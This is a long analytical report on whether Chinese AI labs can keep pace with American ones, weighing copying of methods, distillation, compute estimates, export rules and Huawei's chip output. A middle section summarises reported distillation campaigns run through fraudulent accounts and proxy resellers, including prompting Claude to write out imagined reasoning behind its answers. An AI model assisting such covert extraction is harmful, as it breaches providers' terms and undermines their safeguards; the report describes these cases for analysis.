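An earlier case from biology shows that a team can build a similar system without knowing all the details of the original. In late 2020 DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew the outline of its design but not the exact architecture or training methods. The team built a similar program, RoseTTAFold, in about seven months and published it on the day DeepMind released the missing details.

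RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. The missing details may explain only part of this difference. Ho estimated that the academics used 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half as much as DeepMind, though he thought AlphaFold 2 was probably the more efficient program. The academics had 64 chips, and a company with thousands might have come closer to AlphaFold 2's score.

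Copying a language model also requires experiments to find out which ideas work, followed by a new training run of about three months. Ho points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more compute for experiments than for final runs, so copying has not removed their need to do research.

Copying may still save some experiments. A lab that can skip some failed ideas should use a larger share of its research compute for final training runs. MiniMax's share is more than twice OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is about the same as OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether this is true in general.

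### Secrecy at the leading labs

Mistral, Nvidia, Ai2 and Cursor have shown that Chinese methods can reach Western developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google matter most to the forecast, but they publish little about how they train their best models. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these three companies adopted DeepSeek's methods, already had them or use something better.

Some observers thought the American labs had little to learn. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published in early 2025 by the British defence think tank RUSI, argued that Western companies had already experimented with many of the techniques. IBM's Kaoutar El Maghraoui, whom McConnon and Nicoud quote in *DeepSeek goes global, AI goes local*, called DeepSeek's work "mostly a clever and effective implementation of already existing techniques".

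Mixture of experts, multi-token prediction and 8-bit training all existed before DeepSeek used them, and its reinforcement learning method, GRPO, is a simplification of the earlier PPO. Multi-head latent attention was a more original contribution. But combining known techniques in one very large model was difficult, and a lab that had tested each of them separately could not necessarily match DeepSeek-V3's efficiency.

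OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are one of the few sources of direct evidence on how these methods spread. They use the older approach to attention, even though DeepSeek had published MLA more than a year earlier. OpenAI may have judged MLA not worth the trouble, or it may use better methods only in its closed models.

Secrecy also hides which methods Chinese labs lack. Epoch AI estimated that the leading American labs were six months ahead in efficiency when R1 came out, but no one outside those labs can list the methods behind that lead. Chinese labs have to work them out from the American labs' products, rumours and the people they hire.

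### Researchers who change employers

Hiring is the most direct way to learn a secret method. Ho describes researchers moving from companies with more compute to companies with less, such as from OpenAI to Mistral, and from universities with few chips to the largest labs.

Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, according to Ho, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho suspects the pay gap is part of why the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

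A small flow of researchers to Chinese labs could carry more new information than a larger flow to American labs. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for a Chinese lab may know methods that OpenAI has never published. DeepSeek has already published many of its methods, so a researcher who leaves it for an American lab brings practical skill but probably less new information. Ho gives no count of moves between the two countries, so the size of this effect is unknown.

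### Can copying make up for less compute?

Ho concluded in April 2026 that copying probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, mainly because labs with more compute copy too. They read other labs' papers, download their weights and hire their staff.

Ho also looked for evidence from other industries. Economists have found that when other companies working on similar technology increase their research spending by 10%, a company's own market value rises by 2% to 3%. Ho doubted that a similar benefit could make up for having a tenth of the compute. He acknowledged that market value and AI performance are not directly comparable, so the figure adds little to his case.

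American and Chinese labs copy from each other, but fast copying should help the follower more because it usually has more to learn. Reasoning models are the clearest example, and Ho made an exception for breakthroughs of that size. But copying can at best bring the follower's methods level with the leader's, and the difference in compute would remain. Ho expected followers to gain more from distillation, but probably still too little to offset a tenfold difference in compute.

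### Does scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

Chinese labs may instead keep discovering better methods because they have fewer chips. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst at the Futurum Group, made this case to Fortune, saying that Chinese labs had found ways to cut the compute needed for attention by an order of magnitude, while American labs at first applied more compute to an inefficient technique (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). CSIS also linked DeepSeek's efficiency to its limited access to the best chips.

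DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips. The links between these chips in a server ran at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 for the H100, and the links between servers were slower still. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over eight servers but allowed each token to use experts on no more than four, which reduced traffic on the slowest links. Even so, the chips would have spent about as long exchanging data as computing, so DeepSeek wrote a scheduling program, DualPipe, that lets them do both at the same time.

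These methods mostly made up for slower hardware. Zhao and colleagues calculated that V3 could generate at most 67 tokens per second for each user on a network like DeepSeek's. The theoretical limit is about 1,200 on Nvidia's GB200 system, which links 72 chips at high speed. Better hardware would therefore make the same model up to 18 times faster, compared with a 1.8-fold gain from MTP.

Attention methods that use less compute help every lab, though scarce compute may well have pushed Chinese labs to work on them harder. Ho adds that a lab with small training runs can take more risks on radical ideas, since a failed run costs less. Frontier labs may prefer proven methods for their very large runs. Yet he notes that the labs with the most compute produced modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, though he concedes that they may not have needed all that compute to discover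 them.

Chinese labs' statements and actions in 2026 suggest that they see efficiency as a complement to compute. In its technical report on Kimi K3, Moonshot wrote that quick gains from letting models reason for longer had hidden a lack of pre-training. It considered this an important reason why its models had fallen further behind the frontier, according to Huxiu. For K3, it returned to large-scale pre-training. Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 by keeping GLM-5.2's base model and using more compute for RL over longer tasks. DeepSeek is making its infrastructure more efficient and designing its models to suit Chinese chips, but it also wants to build larger models.

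DeepSeek had also wanted more chips for V3. Its engineers designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but they deployed just over 2,000 and attributed the shortfall to "policy and regulatory constraints".

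## How much Chinese labs gain from training on American models' outputs

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, mostly helps the lab that is behind, while papers and open weights help labs in both countries. A Chinese lab can train its own model on answers from Claude or GPT, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no better outside model to use. They distill their own large models into cheaper products, and labs like them use unreleased models to write training data, but they must first pay to build those models.

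A large gain for Chinese labs from distillation would contradict the forecast's second premise, that neither side benefits much more than the other from shared techniques. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers also build products on Chinese open models. This helps companies such as Cursor more than the leading labs, which already have stronger models of their own.

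### Probabilities, written answers and grades

People use the word "distillation" loosely. Strict distillation trains a "student" model to match all of a "teacher" model's probabilities. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 90%, "Sydney" 8% and everything else 2%. The student learns from the whole list, including which wrong answer is tempting. For each token it writes, training minimises

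−Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's.

A student model trained on written answers sees only the word the teacher produced, such as "Canberra", so training minimises −log q, where q is the probability the student gives that word's token. Outside customers are normally limited to this weaker method because companies that sell access to a model don't reveal its full probabilities. Lambert made this point in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* and argued that "synthetic data" would be a better name for the practice.

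A lab can also use a stronger model as a judge. The student model writes its own answers, the stronger model grades them, and the grades serve as rewards in RL.

### Measured gains

The clearest public experiment is DeepSeek's use of R1 to train smaller Qwen models. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calculated that this training used about 4 billion tokens (800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each). V3's pre-training used 3,700 times as many. Ho classed the experiment as strict distillation, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on written examples. The results are therefore a fair guide to what a lab can learn from another model's text, if the text includes that model's reasoning.

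| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's skill at routine mathematics problems but less than half of its score in doctoral-level science. Ho estimated that the students' gains were equivalent to cutting pre-training compute severalfold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. He distrusted such a wide range and looked for evidence covering more skills.

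Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers combined distillation with other improvements, so Ho treats the sixfold reduction in tokens as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. That limit applies only to this project, and a lab with a better teacher model might gain more.

OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. Voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but models that get similar votes can still differ greatly on harder work. For example, the mini models often do worse at recalling facts.

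Ho tentatively concluded that distillation makes a follower several times more efficient, but not ten times. American companies have ten times as much raw compute, yet Chinese labs' recent lag fits an American advantage of only two to five times in effective compute. If Ho is right, distillation could account for the whole difference. This doesn't show that it did, because the tenfold figure compares companies' total compute and may overstate the difference between individual models.

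### Anthropic's counts

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the labs' requests with those of ordinary customers.

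In a June letter to two US senators, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign. The letter described almost 25,000 accounts operating over about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

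| Anthropic's statement | Lab | Exchanges | Skills or models targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agent skills, coding, computer use, vision |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Claude, from 22 April to 5 June |
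| September 2026 | Alibaba | 151 million | Reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. American labs hide their models' real reasoning, which is the most useful text for training. To get around this, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already given and write it out step by step.

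Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, estimated in Interconnects that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is 8 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens of written examples in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

He called DeepSeek's share negligible. Assuming the same lengths, it comes to between 1.5 billion and 4 billion tokens, at most about as much as the Qwen experiment used. That would be enough to teach a small model one kind of task, but it could explain only a little of a frontier model's ability.

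Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are harder to dismiss. If they were as long as Lambert assumed, they would contain at least 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of V3's pre-training data. But they may have been much shorter. Anthropic also cannot see which exchanges a lab kept for training.

### The American advisory

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made the US government's most detailed accusation in a joint advisory on distillation. They wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

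The agencies support this claim by citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They don't estimate how much any model improved, so the advisory is much stronger evidence that distillation happened than that it was decisive.

The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both. Versions of V3 released after GPT-5 could have been trained on its outputs, but the original V3 and every version of R1 could not. The list does include older models, such as GPT-4o, that DeepSeek could have used in time. Just Security reported that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service.

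The agencies called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data, although DeepSeek had never presented it as a total. Buying the data might not have added much. At o1's list price of $60 per million tokens, the 4 billion tokens in the Qwen experiment would have cost $240,000. The main saving would have come from the research that DeepSeek could skip.

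The agencies also wrote that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that they presented this as an inference and gave no direct evidence of state coordination.

### China's replies

China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to Osmonbekov. The commerce ministry said they had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). None of the six companies answered requests for comment from The Next Web, according to its article *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

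US Commerce Department officials raised the distillation of American models with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026. The Chinese side privately defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Reuters revealed the exchange in November, in an investigation that AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

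Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which show that some of the work was public. In November 2024, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples built from about 5,000 of o1's answers. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones.

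An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. None of the three gave a measurement, and both sides have an interest in how much of the progress is attributed to distillation.

The "one factor" account fits the evidence better. DeepSeek published GRPO before OpenAI released o1, and it trained R1-Zero to reason without showing it worked solutions from people or other models. The base model may still have been trained on some AI-written text from the web. But if Ho is right about a several-fold gain, distillation would be one of the most important factors.

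### What a student must still learn by itself

Distillation usually comes early in post-training. The student model imitates a few million good answers at most, which gives it a rough version of a skill. Reinforcement learning (RL) then improves that skill, but it has to use the student's own attempts. In the RL algorithm GRPO, for instance, the update depends on how likely the student was to write each token of its own answer, so another model's answer can't simply replace it. Generating these attempts uses most of the compute in RL, and a lab that distills still has to pay for that compute.

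Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argued in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that imitation is helpful but far from essential. RL can improve a model only on types of problems it already sometimes solves. Without a teacher to imitate, a lab can have the model try each problem many times and train it on the correct answers. This takes more compute, which Chinese labs are short of, so imitation helps them more than it helps labs that have plenty.

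The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that distillation now happens during RL and matters more than before. Anthropic's account of DeepSeek using Claude as a grader partly supports this. Lambert replied in *How distillation is used today* that DeepSeek's sample was too small for a serious training run, that such graders are unreliable, and that Chinese labs couldn't afford to use a model as expensive as Fable 5 this way. He thinks distillation is becoming less important overall because RL now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

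Copying another model's answers is also harder than it looks. The strongest model's answers are often not the best to train on, and some models' answers make the new model worse for reasons that researchers don't understand well. Lambert and others who publish their training data struggled to get better results when they tried switching to answers from stronger models.

Lambert expects distillation to help most when a lab enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems on which American models are far ahead. A few good solutions from an American model could give a Chinese lab a starting point.

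A model trained on another model's outputs can overtake it. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and he believes this was largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well. A Chinese lab's model could overtake an American one in the same way, but the lab would need to add enough of its own training before the American lab released a better model.

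American labs can also limit distillation by restricting access to a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so Chinese labs had no ordinary way to collect its outputs. The further American labs' internal models are ahead of the ones they sell, the less distillation can help Chinese labs catch up with the internal models.

### Does distillation explain Kimi K3's weak spots?

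Kimi K3 is near the top on common benchmarks but much weaker at hacking. On a test of exploiting browser flaws, it scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. Anthropic's safety filters block advanced hacking requests, so training data collected from Claude would contain little of that skill. The British and American testers switched off such filters for the American models, so they measured abilities that Moonshot could hardly have copied.

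This is plausible, but other explanations fit the same scores. Moonshot reported no cybersecurity results among K3's 35 benchmarks and may not have trained the model for hacking. DeepSeek's V4 Pro also did badly at rewriting software in another language and at solving abstract puzzles, neither of which safety filters block. Tuning for public benchmarks or a shortage of reinforcement learning would explain those weaknesses better.

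The timing is also evidence against filters being the main cause. UK AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind on hacking, close to their lag of three to seven months on the ECI. If Chinese labs depended on American answers and could not get them for hacking, their lag there should be much longer than their general lag. The hacking lag has instead shortened since the start of 2025, when it was six to ten months. A better test would compare K3's results on unfamiliar tasks that Claude refuses and equally unfamiliar tasks that Claude performs.

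Moonshot may not have gained much from Fable 5, Anthropic's best model, either. The American agencies wrote that Moonshot used "significant" Fable 5 data to train K3. But Fable 5 came out in June 2026 and K3 in July, and Lambert concluded that Fable 5 probably arrived too late to have any effect. Moonshot could have added some of Fable 5's answers in a last round of fine-tuning, but a month was too short for them to shape K3's pre-training or much of its RL. Moonshot had much more time to train on older Claude models, which the agencies also list.

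### The crackdown and its likely effect on the lag

As of June 2026, US export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation at scale (Osmonbekov 2026, Fortune). Most of the restrictions so far have come from AI companies. Anthropic has built software to find suspicious patterns across accounts, tightened identity checks on the account types that proxies exploit most, and shared technical evidence with other labs. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers.

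In September the agencies asked all American AI companies to take similar steps. They also recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, for example by showing less reasoning. Companies would not tell these users, since a distiller who noticed could switch to another account. A customer wrongly suspected of distilling would also get worse answers without knowing it.

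Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as detection improves, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But the defences Anthropic announced in February have not kept distillers out. The Alibaba campaign it reported in June began two months after that announcement, though the larger numbers since then may partly reflect better detection. Lambert thinks a complete block is almost impossible while American labs sell access to their best models over the internet, and that restricting chips would have far more effect.

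If the crackdown worked, the lag should grow. Effective compute grows 15-fold a year, so a Chinese lab that lost a twofold efficiency gain would fall about three months further behind, and one that lost a threefold gain would fall about five months further behind. The average lag of open models, which was four months in 2026, would then grow to between seven and nine months.

These figures assume that Chinese labs find no substitute for American models' outputs, but they have several. Millidge points out that American labs pay human experts to write solutions, and China has plenty of experts who could do the same. Chinese labs have preferred to copy from models because it is much cheaper. They can also train on the outputs of one another's open models, which are now good enough for this to work for many skills. If substitutes left a lab only 1.3 times less efficient than before, its lag would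 grow by about a month.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs most and large technology companies least, because the large companies have their own data. By that reasoning, Moonshot and MiniMax should fall behind Alibaba and ByteDance. But Anthropic attributes its largest count to Alibaba, so Claude's answers are apparently still of some use to a company with plenty of its own data.

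A longer lag would not by itself show that the crackdown had worked, because a wider gap in compute would also lengthen it. Losing access to American teacher models should hurt Chinese labs most in new fields such as research-level physics, where few open models can replace Claude or GPT, and least in school mathematics, where many can. A chip shortage should slow the labs more evenly across fields. Neither pattern would appear immediately, since labs can keep using the answers they have already collected.

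## How large the compute gap is and whether it is growing

Chinese labs that lose access to American models' answers will depend more on their own chips. The forecast assumes that Western labs have considerably more compute, that this compute gives them more capable models, and that they will keep this advantage. Estimates of the gap range from about fivefold to about 25-fold, mostly because some compare single training runs, some compare the compute a company pays for in a year, and some compare all the chips in a country.

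Chips also differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts divide a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's B200 and B300 each count as about 2.5 H100s, and Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76. The measure doesn't account for memory, software or the links between chips. Epoch AI thinks it probably overstates Huawei's computing power, because Huawei's software gets less performance out of each chip than Nvidia's does.

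### Training runs and the sites that host them

The leading American labs don't publish the training compute of their best models. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the gap between the largest American and Chinese training runs had grown, "though not dramatically so". Its earlier estimates of the compute used to train OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 differed tenfold, but the o1 figure was a guess.

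Satellite photographs reveal more about data centres than companies disclose about training runs. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units, estimated how much heat these could remove, and worked out from that how much electricity the servers could use. Coloured blurs on the fans showed which buildings were running. Cottier and Bye then assumed that Huawei had filled those buildings with chips it sold about four months earlier, mostly 910Cs.

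Horinger's estimated capacity is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and even the top of the interval would be only about 12%. Of the Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined, only two were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The largest American site had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, and Huawei's Horinger site reached that size two years later. *Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, 2026) projects that the site will grow to 141,000 in early 2028. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 passed that level between September 2024 and February 2025, which would put Horinger at least three years behind. The size of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened.

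Huawei's Horinger site is still big enough for a very large training run. If a lab used the whole site for 90 days at a quarter of its theoretical speed, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, 100 times as many as DeepSeek needed for V3. This supports Heim's point that China can find enough chips for a few important projects. But the site probably serves many customers, and a lab that used all of it for training would need other chips for its experiments and users.

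### What companies spend

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. MiniMax and Z.ai are small companies, so the comparison is weak evidence about Alibaba or ByteDance. According to Brookings, Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026.

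Tencent and Alibaba together invested about 120 billion yuan (roughly $17 billion) in AI in one quarter of 2026, Huxiu reported. At that rate they would spend nearly $70 billion in a year, about a tenth of what the four American companies planned. Much of the American money pays for data centres that other companies use, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. It estimates OpenAI's capacity at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and says Anthropic had significantly less at the end of 2025.

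The gap in training runs may be smaller than the gap in compute budgets, because a smaller lab may put a larger share of its research compute into final runs. Suppose a Chinese lab has a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. If it puts 23% of that compute into final runs, which is Denain and Wu's estimate for MiniMax, against OpenAI's 10%, its runs are about a quarter the size of OpenAI's. At Z.ai's 12%, they are about an eighth the size. A fourfold gap in training runs falls within the two- to fivefold advantage in effective compute that the recent lag of Chinese models implies, so a tenfold gap in budgets could exist alongside a lag of only a few months.

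To do this, the Chinese lab has to run fewer experiments. It may therefore keep up for one generation of models but discover fewer of the methods it needs for the next, unless it can learn them from others.

### National totals

*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States had about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, roughly a fivefold gap. It also cites a RAND estimate that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be tenfold. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the overall ratio at about 10 to 1. The higher figure is probably the better guide for 2026 because American companies have built so much since then.

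These ratios are based on where the chips are located, but some of the chips' users are in other countries. Chinese companies rent chips abroad, and American companies serve customers all over the world.

National totals are also a poor guide to how many chips one lab can use. The AI Futures Project expected China to pool most of its chips in one project, but that had not happened as of late 2026. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies building competitive models, including a food-delivery company and a phone maker. Gul considers this a strength because no single failure would remove China from the frontier. But it also divides China's smaller stock of chips among more labs.

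### Nvidia chips inside China

The oldest source of Chinese compute is the Nvidia hardware that companies bought before the export controls. DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, went from 100 chips in 2015 to 1,000 in 2019, and then bought the 10,000 A100s that DeepSeek later used. According to CSIS, only four other Chinese companies, all major technology companies, had that many at the time. DeepSeek's reported 50,000 Hopper chips provide less compute than 50,000 H100s would, because some are the much slower H20s. These chips remain useful for years, but they supply a shrinking share of the compute a frontier lab needs.

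Chinese labs still want Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI expected them to prefer training on Western chips for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented.

Legal chip sales to China have depended on Washington's changing decisions. In 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, and Nvidia sold none in China in the quarter that ended that July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. By October the government had approved only limited quantities. It was also considering whether to allow sales of the B30A, a chip 12 times as powerful as the H20, according to the Institute for Progress' *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025).

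In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Administration officials stressed that Nvidia's Blackwell chips had superseded it, but AI Frontiers pointed out that many of the largest AI supercomputers still used H200s. The Institute for Progress estimated that Blackwell clusters were only 1.5 times better for training, so a Chinese lab with enough H200s could build an equally capable cluster for 50% more.

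These sales could change the forecast's result if they were large. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that a hypothetical sale of three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Three million H200s would be more than three times Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

Smuggling is the hardest source to measure, though Amodei expected it to matter less as clusters grew. Enforcement has been uneven, and in November 2026 American lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into Nvidia chips diverted through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Smugglers also bring in memory for Huawei's chips, and memory is easier to hide than server racks.

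### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Until late 2026 a Chinese company could avoid the controls on buying chips by renting them in another country. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put this foreign capacity at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the 2026 figure is right, Chinese companies gained more compute from foreign clouds than from Huawei's whole output that year.

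In January 2025 the Biden administration had issued a broader rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but for 18 months it did not clarify which parts still applied.

A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally withdraws most of the AI Diffusion Rule and makes two changes that matter for Chinese labs:

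- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. This applies worldwide.
- Exporters need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the buyer qualifies as an American company.

The rule sets the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second times the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, fewer than half the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used to train V3. Below the threshold, a Chinese lab can still rent enough chips for experiments, but not enough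 to train a frontier model.

Operators also can't get around the rule by splitting a customer's work among several sites, because it adds up the compute of data centres that share workloads. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

The rule depends on what the exporter knows, so a Chinese customer may get around it by buying through a company registered elsewhere. ChinaTalk had argued that to enforce its existing controls, the government would need something like the identity checks banks make on their customers. The Commerce Department is also taking comments until January 2027 and could change the threshold. Still, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reported that the rule and the crackdown on distillation had together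 put China's developers in sudden difficulty.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

Export controls limit how many chips Huawei can make and how good they are, though they don't stop it from selling chips in China. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei would produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. They estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia would make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s.

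Memory is the main bottleneck in Chinese AI chip production. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor to feed it data quickly, and Chinese companies have only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch AI's breakdown of Huawei's 2026 production shows its dependence on foreign supplies.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
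| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung memory stockpiled in 2024, and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

About a third of the chips rely on stockpiled or smuggled memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile in 2026. Half of the total is the 950PR, which Huawei designed for processing users' prompts, where slow memory matters less, so the total overstates how useful Huawei's 2026 output is for training.

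Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, though its uncertainty range extends to 6%. The Hudson Institute cites Institute for Progress estimates that put Huawei at 1% to 2% of American production in 2026. These estimates differ widely on Huawei's output, but they all put it far below Nvidia's.

Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best by linking many weak chips into one system. Huawei also plans to quadruple performance per chip by 2028. But its manufacturing partner, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced machines for printing chips, so most of the gain must come from putting more silicon into each package, which makes defects more likely and more expensive. Nvidia is enlarging its packages too, and its manufacturer can fit about twice as many transistors into the same area. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips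 to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Chinese labs have begun to train large models on domestic chips despite these problems. In June 2026 the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, which it trained without any Nvidia hardware, according to Gul. Meituan claimed to have used 50,000 Chinese accelerators for a model with a trillion parameters. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treated that claim's technical plausibility as an open question.

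By the end of June, LongCat was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. This shows that customers found it useful for its price, but usage is a poor measure of whether a model is at the frontier. If Meituan's claim is correct, the quality of Chinese chips no longer prevents large training runs, and the number of chips matters more.

### Is the gap growing?

Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed in April 2026 that the overall compute gap had not changed much. He thought it was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and might widen, because American labs would soon have data centres with millions of chips. He was less sure about later years, when China might catch up in making chips.

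If American companies took 70% of Nvidia's 2026 output, in line with their earlier share of the world's compute, they added about 16 million H100-equivalents, roughly 18 times Huawei's production that year. Whether the existing ratio of American to Chinese compute is 5 to 1 or 10 to 1, additions at 18 to 1 would widen the gap quickly.

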